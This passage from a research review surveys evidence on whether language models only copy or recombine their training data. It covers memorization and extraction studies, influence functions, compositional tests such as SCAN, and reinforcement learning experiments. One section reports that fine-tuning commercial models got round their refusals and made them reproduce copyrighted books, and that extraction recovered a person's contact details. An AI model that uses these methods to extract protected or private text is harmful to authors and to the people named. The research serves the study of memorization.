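The 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4 would make about 4 × 10^11 passages of 80 tokens, or one for every 20 sets. That comparison understates how many sets the data could cover, because a passage that uses ten skills contains 252 sets of five. But with 10,000 skills there are about 8 × 10^17 sets, and even if every passage used ten skills, the passages would cover only a tiny fraction of them. A model that could handle a tenth of those sets would have to handle many it had never seen.

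The theory also predicts how this ability grows. Arora and Goyal relied on the observation that when developers make both a model and its training set ten times larger, the model's avoidable prediction error roughly halves. If texts are joined in pairs, each pair draws on twice as many skills and contains up to twice as many errors, so halving the error brings a pair back to the level of a single text before. The larger model should therefore handle pairs of skills about as well as the smaller one handled single skills, and another tenfold increase should extend this to sets of four. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead assumes that advanced skills build on simpler ones, and it predicts a sudden jump in ability once enough skills connect.

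Arora and Goyal's derivation relies on the rule about error, which comes from tests on text held back from training, so it already assumes that models cope with unseen text. It also assumes random mixing, so new combinations are drawn from the same source as the old ones. Arora and Goyal say that their measure of competence does not cover a change in the kind of text, so their argument cannot refute the coverage claim.

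In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the counting argument. They asked models to write a few sentences on an uncommon topic that illustrated several skills chosen at random from a list of about 100. When the topic was duelling, GPT-4 had to combine self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics, and it wrote that victory in "this dance with steel" was as certain as an object's fall. The researchers tried the four-skill version themselves and took over seven minutes per question. In the strictest version of the test, which left out common skills and penalized answers that named the skills, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill questions and 8% of the six-skill ones, counting the best of three attempts.

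They then estimated how often each combination would have appeared in training. If *pₛ* is the share of sentences that show a given skill, *pₜ* the share on a given topic and L the number of sentences, a set of *k* skills on one topic should appear about *pₛ*^*k* × *pₜ* × L times. In a public collection of some 50 billion sentences, the expected count was at most 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. At most 7% of the five-skill combinations could therefore have appeared there, so over a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills must have been new, as were nearly all of its successes with six.

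The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers could check only for pairs, and GPT-4's real training data are secret. If there were thirty times as many sentences, the guarantee for five skills would no longer hold, but the six-skill figure would rise only to 3%, well below 8%. GPT-4 was also the main grader, with people checking samples. The model has long been superseded, but one clear success is enough to show that a language model can produce combinations it has not seen, which rules out the copying claim for those answers. A defender of shallow recombination could reply that a metaphor or a syllogism is a template, and counting combinations does not resolve that objection.

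### Outplaying the players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that an imitator can be better than the people it imitates. They trained small language models to predict the next move in records of online chess games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and another only on games by players rated up to 1300, and both reached a rating of about 1500.

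The improvement came from how the program picked moves, which depends on a setting called temperature that controls how strongly it favours the most likely move. At the normal setting, the model plays like a randomly chosen player from its data, and the researchers proved that, under their assumptions, it cannot beat the best of those players. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of twelve worse moves, each 5% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time.

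The vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of the players make the same mistake, the low-temperature model always makes it too. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, and the researchers suggested that those players' choices were too similar. They said that their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

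Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, added two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They trained models on texts by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, voting among them raised the model's accuracy above 80%. A model can also learn which experts to follow, provided they write mostly about what they know. It can also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. This was harder. Accuracy was 34%, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts, but rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. The researchers said their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

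### Whether computation can add anything

A more general argument that a model cannot produce more than its data contain rests on a theorem from information theory, which states that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain why this does not settle the matter, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games such as chess from only the rules and games against itself. AlphaZero played better than any person, yet by the standard measures it learned almost nothing, because a short program containing the rules and the training method would reproduce the trained system.

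The standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who already has access to every consequence of the rules. Turing criticized this assumption in his reply to Lovelace. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for what an observer with limited computing power can learn. It is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a set limit on computation. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a few fixed rules, moving objects appear that are not specified in the rules. A learner without the computing power to simulate every cell has reason to learn how these objects behave, and may end up with more structure than the rules contain. Finzi and colleagues add that such structure is not guaranteed to help with any particular unfamiliar task.

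Reinforcement learning gives language models a similar source of training examples. Domingos's formula does not exclude these examples, because it sums over training examples regardless of where they came from.

Theory can therefore refute the arguments that training by imitation, or by gradient descent, makes novelty impossible. It can also establish shallow recombination for a simple enough network, as Kamb and Ganguli nearly did. For large language models it cannot yet do either. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the field, calls theoretical understanding of these models "disproportionately nascent" (Gan, Ren et al., 2026). The theorems assume or leave open the details that determine whether a particular model has learned a procedure and how far from its training data the procedure works, so the shallow recombination and coverage claims need experiments. The no-new-ideas claim is even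 further from being proved or disproved, because none of these theories defines an idea.

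## Comparing what models write with what they were trained on

Researchers can test this claim by searching the training data for text a model has written. Some have searched for ordinary output, which shows how often models copy when nobody asks them to. Others have given models the opening of a known passage to see whether they continue it word for word, which shows how much a model could copy.

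### Copying in ordinary use

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, examined GPT-2 and three smaller models trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave each model an opening passage, let it write about 1,000 words, and checked whether runs of words of different lengths appeared in the training set. As a baseline, they did the same with the human text that had originally followed each opening. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For runs of three words, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. Most runs of five or more words were new, and for runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

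Longer runs of words are more likely to be new, because a run is new if any part of it is new. The study's evidence on grammar is therefore more informative. In one model trained on Wikipedia, 74% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. This rules out the simplest version of the shallow recombination claim, in which a model puts new words into stored sentences, but the model could still be recombining smaller fragments.

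The same models sometimes copied long passages. GPT-2 several times reproduced passages of over 1,000 words. The researchers suspected that repetition in the training data caused this copying. All three models trained on Wikipedia produced the same 100-word passage about the Boat Race, a rowing competition, which appeared 56 times in their training set.

These models are now old, and later evidence has weakened the comparison with people. In 2024 Merrill, Smith and Elazar studied Pythia, a newer family of models, and found that runs of more than four words were less novel in the models' text than in human text. Larger models also produced less novel text than smaller ones.

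In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots released in 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They gave the chatbots 15 kinds of ordinary writing task, such as travel posts and tutorials, and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to what the chatbots wrote. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's text was in strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. For the three tasks on which they also compared human writing, the median human text had no such overlap.

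Some of this overlap is stock phrasing, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of responses contained a 100-character match, and 0.01% contained a 1,000-character match. News articles about events before the end of training overlapped nearly twice as much as articles about later events, so memorization still played a part. Encyclopedia entries overlapped most, at over 27%.

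Film reviews were the one category in which people's writing overlapped more than the models' did. The human reviews had an average overlap of over 7%, mostly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 that overlapped by at least 80%, 122 were copies of other reviews.

The web collection ended in March 2022 and was only a substitute for the companies' private training data, so the true overlap may be higher. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, avoids this problem for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It highlights long word-for-word matches in a model's response and shows the training documents that contain them, though these matches don't show whether the documents caused the response.

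The claim that models can only reproduce their training data is false as a statement about everything they write. Even for the model with the most overlap, about 85% of the text had no match as long as a line of print.

### Passages that models can reproduce

A model has memorized more of its training data than its ordinary output shows. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 samples to which the model gave suspiciously high probability. More than 600 were exact copies of training text, including one person's name, address and phone number. Some of the copied strings appeared in only one training document.

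The usual test since then has been to give a model a stretch of training text and check whether it produces the next 50 tokens exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used this test to measure three effects on a family of open models:

- **Model size:** a tenfold larger model completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Duplication:** models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and did so far more often when there were hundreds of copies.
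- **Prompt length:** the largest model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

The sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so these percentages don't describe the training set as a whole. The researchers estimated that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorized at least 1% of its full training set. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), earlier estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model, the data and the method.

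An average can hide very uneven memorization. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. They calculated the probability that a model would produce each 50-token passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This probability falls quickly with length. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1%.

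By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. But it had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and it generated a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel when given only the first few words. The models had memorized very little of most books. *Memorization* (2025), a study of books from Project Gutenberg, linked the difference to a book's popularity, and so to how many copies or quotations of it the training data probably contained.

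Commercial models have memorized whole books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These percentages count only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorized. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

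A refusal shows little about what a model has stored. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the books were already stored. These percentages are high partly because they count matches as short as five words and combine 100 attempts per excerpt. When the models had been fine-tuned on a different author, only 5.6% of the matched words were in runs of over 50 words. But for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, such runs covered 68.9% of the book, which is very hard to explain except by memorization.

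### When a match is evidence of copying

A model can also produce a passage from its training data without having memorized it. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers found passages that a model could complete exactly, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also removed every sequence that shared a short run of tokens with those passages, the figure fell to about 1%. Near-duplicates therefore probably explain most of the 40%. Other passages were predictable, such as a list that runs "Part I, Part II, Part III".

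*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) checked whether a model was also likely to write the same continuation after unrelated openings. For example, "John Doe" is a likely ending for many sentences about an unnamed man. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under the usual test could be explained by how common they were.

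Running the same test on text the model cannot have seen shows how often it can continue a passage correctly by prediction alone. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of an OLMo model with 5,000 from entries written after its training ended. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was prediction. It correctly produced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages and for one new passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

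Aerni and colleagues' 50-character strings are only about 12 to 17 tokens long, so some of those matches are probably coincidences, but coincidence can't explain a match as long as a novel. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran their test on books published after Llama's training, the only passages that passed were copyright notices and popular quotations.

Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can store text it will almost never write. Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any original passage in a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least likely memorized passages would take longer than the age of the universe to appear, even at a thousand attempts per second.

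### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would limit how much of its training data it could have memorized. They trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. They then measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings using the model. As they added more strings, this saving grew until it reached a ceiling, which they took to be the model's capacity.

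One of their examples is a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its capacity would be

8 × 10^9 × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10^10 bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

One estimate puts the training text at about 7 terabytes, which is low for so many tokens. Even so, the model's capacity of 3.6 gigabytes could hold only about 0.05% of it. But at the same number of bytes per token, a 100,000-token novel would take up less than 50 kilobytes, so the model could hold over 70,000 novels if it stored nothing else. A model can therefore memorize many books while memorizing almost none of its training data overall.

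The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain. Morris and colleagues list capacities for models with under 7 million parameters, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter using random labels instead of random strings. If the lower figure is right, the model could store even less of its training set. To hold all of it, the model's true capacity per parameter would have to be nearly 2,000 times the higher estimate.

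A model has limited storage, so to predict ordinary text well it must rely mostly on patterns that recur across many documents. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, they found that once the data exceeded a model's capacity, it stored less about individual samples and learned more general patterns. These patterns could be procedures, but they could also be templates, which take up little space because a model can reuse them. The storage limit is strong evidence against the copying claim but much weaker evidence against the shallow recombination claim.

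### Tracing answers to training documents

Text matching misses ideas that a model has reworded, which is also why plagiarism in AI-written research is hard to detect. A model could take an entire argument from one document without repeating any of its phrases. Influence functions can sometimes find such a connection because they estimate how a model's response would have changed if a given document had counted slightly more in training, rather than comparing words.

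The direct way to find out would be to train the model again with and without the document, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. The approximation is

influence of *x* on the response = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*x*)

Here L(*x*) is the model's error on document *x*, f measures how probable the response is under the model, and ∇ denotes the gradient, the sensitivity of L or f to each parameter. H⁻¹ adjusts for how much a parameter change in each direction would raise the error on the rest of the training data. Domingos's formula also multiplies two sets of sensitivities, but it sums the products over the whole of training, while influence functions use only the trained model.

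Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

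For the factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Each factual question also depended on largely different documents, while a document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers. The most influential documents for the slope questions often contained a formula or code for finding a slope.

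This is good evidence that the models did not look up their mathematical answers, but weaker evidence about what they did instead. A model that used a stored template for slope problems would also draw on the same documents each time, so the result does not rule out shallow recombination. The result also fits the coverage claim well, since the training data contained worked examples of the tasks the models could do.

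Ruis and colleagues could examine only a small sample of the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, so they may have missed more influential documents. Their method also relies on several approximations, although removing the documents it ranked highest from a fine-tuning set reduced a model's accuracy more than removing random ones. The study ranked only pretraining documents, so it could not trace what a model learns during reinforcement learning.

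## Training experiments on combining skills learned apart

Researchers who train a network themselves choose its training data, so they can teach it several skills separately, withhold certain combinations of those skills, and then test it on those combinations. A network that passes cannot have stored the answers. It has combined skills it learned separately, which is called compositional generalization. Many networks have failed such tests. In several cases, researchers later got a network to pass by changing how they trained it, so a failure may be due more to the training than to a limit on what networks can learn.

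### A verb the network knew only by itself

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known test of this kind, called SCAN, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity. It contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

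"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" repeats the walk three times, and "and" puts the two parts in order. There are only 13 words, so a network that learned what each one does could carry out every command.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language tasks before the transformer, which today's language models use. When they withheld a random fifth of the commands from training, the best network got 99.8% of the withheld commands right. When they trained a network on only 4% of the commands, it got about 93% of the rest right. In a harder test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of combination. Lake and Baroni tested 180 network variants on commands such as "jump twice", and the best got 1.2% right.

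Networks scored about 90% on the same test with "turn left". The left-turn action also occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jump action occurred only with the bare word "jump". The network's representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other. In the "turn left" test, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Nobody who understood the first command would fail on the second, so the shallow recombination claim fits these networks well.

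The test was also harder than it looks. A person knows that "jump" is a verb, but a network whose training data contains "jump" only on its own has no evidence that it combines with other words. Lake and Baroni acknowledged this and added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with eight examples and 88.4% with 32. The network could learn to combine "jump", but it did so gradually, whereas someone who had grasped a rule would do so all at once.

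*CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reported better results on SCAN with convolutional networks than with recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional networks' mistakes were still unsystematic. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, and proposed the reverse task of recovering a command from its actions. Models that did well on one task did not always do well on the other.

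In 2023 Lake and Baroni largely removed the failure on new words by changing the training data. They trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages, each with its own word meanings. In each language, the network received a few examples and then had to carry out new commands. Memorizing meanings from earlier languages didn't help, so the network could succeed only by working out the new meanings from the examples and combining them. On a test with nonsense words, it got about 82% right, compared with about 81% for 25 people. It also made mistakes similar to theirs, partly because its training included typical human mistakes.

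Training on varied data taught this network to use a new word, and it made almost no errors on SCAN's "jump" test, but it failed completely on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in its training. The result also does not refute the coverage claim, because the test languages were of the same kind as the training languages.

A large pretrained model could also handle the longer commands. In 2022, researchers at Google gave a successor of GPT-3 a prompt with 14 worked examples of breaking a command into shorter ones. The model solved at least 99% of SCAN's commands, including the long ones. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, it solved only 16% of the long ones, so it had probably not memorized the answers, even though SCAN had been public for years. However, the researchers had supplied the method of breaking commands down.

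### Multiplication as a graph of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for the same weakness in GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They represented each problem as a graph, a diagram in which every intermediate result is a point with arrows from the numbers that produced it. To work out 7 × 49, for example, a person multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the carried 6 to get 34, and puts 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Multiplying longer numbers gives a graph with more points and longer chains of steps.

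Accuracy fell steeply as the number of digits grew. The models were nearly perfect on the smallest multiplication problems, but with two three-digit numbers GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT 55%, and with two five-digit numbers scores were close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps did not help with larger problems, and neither did much longer training, which cost $90,000.

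Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching stored pieces of the graph instead of carrying out a method. They had two main pieces of evidence. The partial calculations a problem required had appeared in the training data much more often for problems a model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. And when GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it was not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake.

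The first finding is only a correlation. Calculations that recur often in training may also be easier, for example because they involve zeros or no carrying, and a model that used a real method with occasional errors would do better on those too. The second finding is stronger evidence, because a correct answer that follows incorrect working must have come from somewhere other than that working. The researchers suggested that the model had memorized the products. This is plausible because there are only 810,000 ways to pair a four-digit number with a two-digit one, few enough for a large model to have stored many of the answers.

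They also argued that models of this kind would inevitably fail on long problems. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability *ε* and gets back on track after a mistake with probability *c*. The probability *sₙ* that it is right after *n* steps then satisfies

*sₙ* ≤ (1 − *ε* − *c*) *sₙ₋₁* + *c*

As the problem gets longer, this limit approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*). If the model recovers only by luck, *c* is close to zero, and so is the model's chance of success. But a model that checks its work can recover more often. With a 2% chance of a mistake and a 50% chance of recovering at each step, the limit is 0.5/0.52, or about 96%. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that models rarely correct themselves.

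The results for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now out of date. Kreitner and colleagues' test showed that GPT-5 can multiply much longer numbers, but it usually fails unless it reasons at length. So a larger model was not enough without the long written working that reinforcement learning encourages. It is also unknown whether GPT-5 was trained on multiplying such long numbers.

### Chain of thought as a "mirage"

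Written reasoning can itself be a learned pattern. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. The models had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

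Two operations make four ordered pairs. The models scored 100% on pairs they had trained on. When the researchers trained them on three pairs and tested them on the fourth, accuracy fell to 0.01%, and it was zero when the test included an operation missing from the training data. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the range of the training data.

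On the missing pair, the models always wrote the intermediate string correctly and then got the second step wrong. If the missing pair is two letter moves in a row, every training example that starts with a letter move continues with a letter replacement. A model could ignore the second instruction in those cases and still fit its training data perfectly. This agrees with the researchers' observation that the models carried out the most similar pair they had been trained on. The errors suggest that the models took a shortcut the data allowed, but they don't show that the models were unable to learn the rule.

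The researchers also corrected the shortcut quickly by fine-tuning the models on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples showed the missing pair. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that success depends on having similar examples in training. But we would also expect this result if the models could already do both steps and only needed evidence that the shortcut was wrong.

The study also includes a theorem that is meant to explain the failures:

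test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here *B* is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A withheld pair never occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2*B*. The theorem then shows only that the error is at most twice its maximum, which is true of any model.

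Most of the study's models were tiny, some with only 62,000 parameters, and critics could point out that two operations leave a lot of room for shortcuts. Size does not seem to fully explain the results, because Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on their letter puzzles. They acknowledge that an artificial task may not capture the variety of natural language. None of their experiments used reinforcement learning.

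*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which suggests that this omission matters. Researchers trained models only on chains of three functions and tested them on new chains of two to eight. With fine-tuning alone, accuracy fell rapidly as the chains got longer, much as Zhao and colleagues would predict. Adding reinforcement learning on the same kind of chain improved accuracy on new combinations by an average of 40.3%, and on familiar combinations by much less.

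### Learning from its own attempts

AlphaZero, a board-game program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network started with random parameters. For each move, a search looked ahead, guided by the network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search ranked highest and the results of the games. After a few hours, it played chess better than the best conventional program. Its training data included no human games, so not all learning systems are limited to rearranging human examples.

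AlphaZero had exact rules and a definite result for every game, and it could begin by playing at random. But a language model that wrote random text would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so developers start from a pretrained model. Further training can reward only what the model writes, so it might only increase how often the model chooses good solutions it could already find.

To test this possibility, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, then

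pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance per try of solving each of ten problems, which gives it about an 87% chance of solving each one at least once in 100 tries. Suppose also that after reinforcement learning it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its score rises from 2% to 60% on a single try but falls from 87% to 60% over 100 tries. The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer problems.

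Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one or a few tries, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could.

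With so many tries, a model could get a correct answer by luck. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

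Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied made models more efficient without giving them new ways to reason. The original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on reasoning written by a stronger one raised its score however many tries it was given. The results are good evidence about the reinforcement learning runs they tested, but the researchers left open whether much more of this training would change their conclusion.

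### Solutions that the original model could not find

*ProRL*, a 2025 study by researchers at Nvidia, addressed that possibility by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed no matter how many tries it was given. Training helped most where the original model had been weakest.

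Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argued that Yue and colleagues had mostly tested skills the models already had, so training did little to encourage new ones. To avoid this, they invented a task that uses 25 functions that change a string of characters. The functions have meaningless names so that a model can't guess what they do. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats and func_15 puts each character in angle brackets. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b».

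The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it knew each function separately. Then they used reinforcement learning on pairs of some of the functions, rewarding only correct answers, and tested the model on combinations of the others. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, although the model had practised only on pairs. On five-function problems, its lead over the earlier model grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with 1,024, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had seen.

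Reinforcement learning on single functions had almost no effect on problems that combined three or more. Rejection fine-tuning, which here meant fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at pairs, also helped little. The resulting model got 15% of new pairs right, compared with 64% after reinforcement learning. The ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic skills for the game solved about 17% of three-number problems, and 35% after reinforcement learning on the string functions. The same training did not help a model without those basic skills.

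The model had learned to combine functions, but imperfectly. If the steps were independent, a 64% success rate on pairs would imply 80% per function and 51% on combinations of three, but the model got only 27% on those. Part of the shortfall may arise because the intermediate strings can grow longer and harder to process. Most of the remaining mistakes were in applying a single function, whereas earlier models had usually ignored the combination or misread its structure.

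Llama had also seen a lot of computer code in pretraining, and code often applies functions to the results of other functions, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing habit. To rule this out, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small transformer on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, if "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and finally "a". The pretraining data showed only one rule at a time.

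In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the token limit on the hardest problems, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". Before this training, it solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 tries each, which implies an average success rate of less than about 0.01% per try. After the training, it could solve problems at these difficulty levels within 16 tries.

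The researchers knew all the rules and could check whether each shortcut was valid. During training, the model came to rely on valid shortcuts and reuse them. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts because it teaches a model to imitate everything in a successful attempt, including steps that were wrong but harmless. Their reinforcement learning method compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so it discourages steps that are common in failures. Models also learned shortcuts much better when their pretraining data contained runs of consecutive reductions than when it contained the same number of reductions scattered among other steps.

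Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, training it to simplify logical expressions. The trained model could apply its shortcuts to expressions with new variables. In seven of nine cases, it also replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, a shortcut it had never been shown or required to use. The replacement is valid because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false.

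These results refute the general statement that reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing solutions more frequent. Here, reinforcement learning built usable methods out of steps that pretraining had supplied. The statement can't be defended by counting a solution with a 0.001% chance as already "in" the original model, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. By that standard, every model would contain the proof of any theorem before training begins. The shortcuts that worked for new variables are also hard to describe as stored fragments, which is evidence against the shallow recombination claim for this task.

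### What the training has to include

Other studies also suggest that models learn to combine skills mainly by practising combinations. In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to teach models pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practising separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks, although practising combined tasks improved the separate skills.

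In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that the second problem needed the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on the pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can start this process by itself. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. The researchers note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A model that never succeeds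 gets no reward signal, so one possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some pairs before reinforcement learning.

Different changes removed different failures. Varied training data taught a small network to use new words, and a large pretrained model followed longer commands once the prompt showed it how to divide them. Rewarding correct answers taught models to combine known steps and to handle longer sequences than they had practised. Performance still depended on length after all of these changes. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, for example, accuracy fell to a few per cent with five functions.

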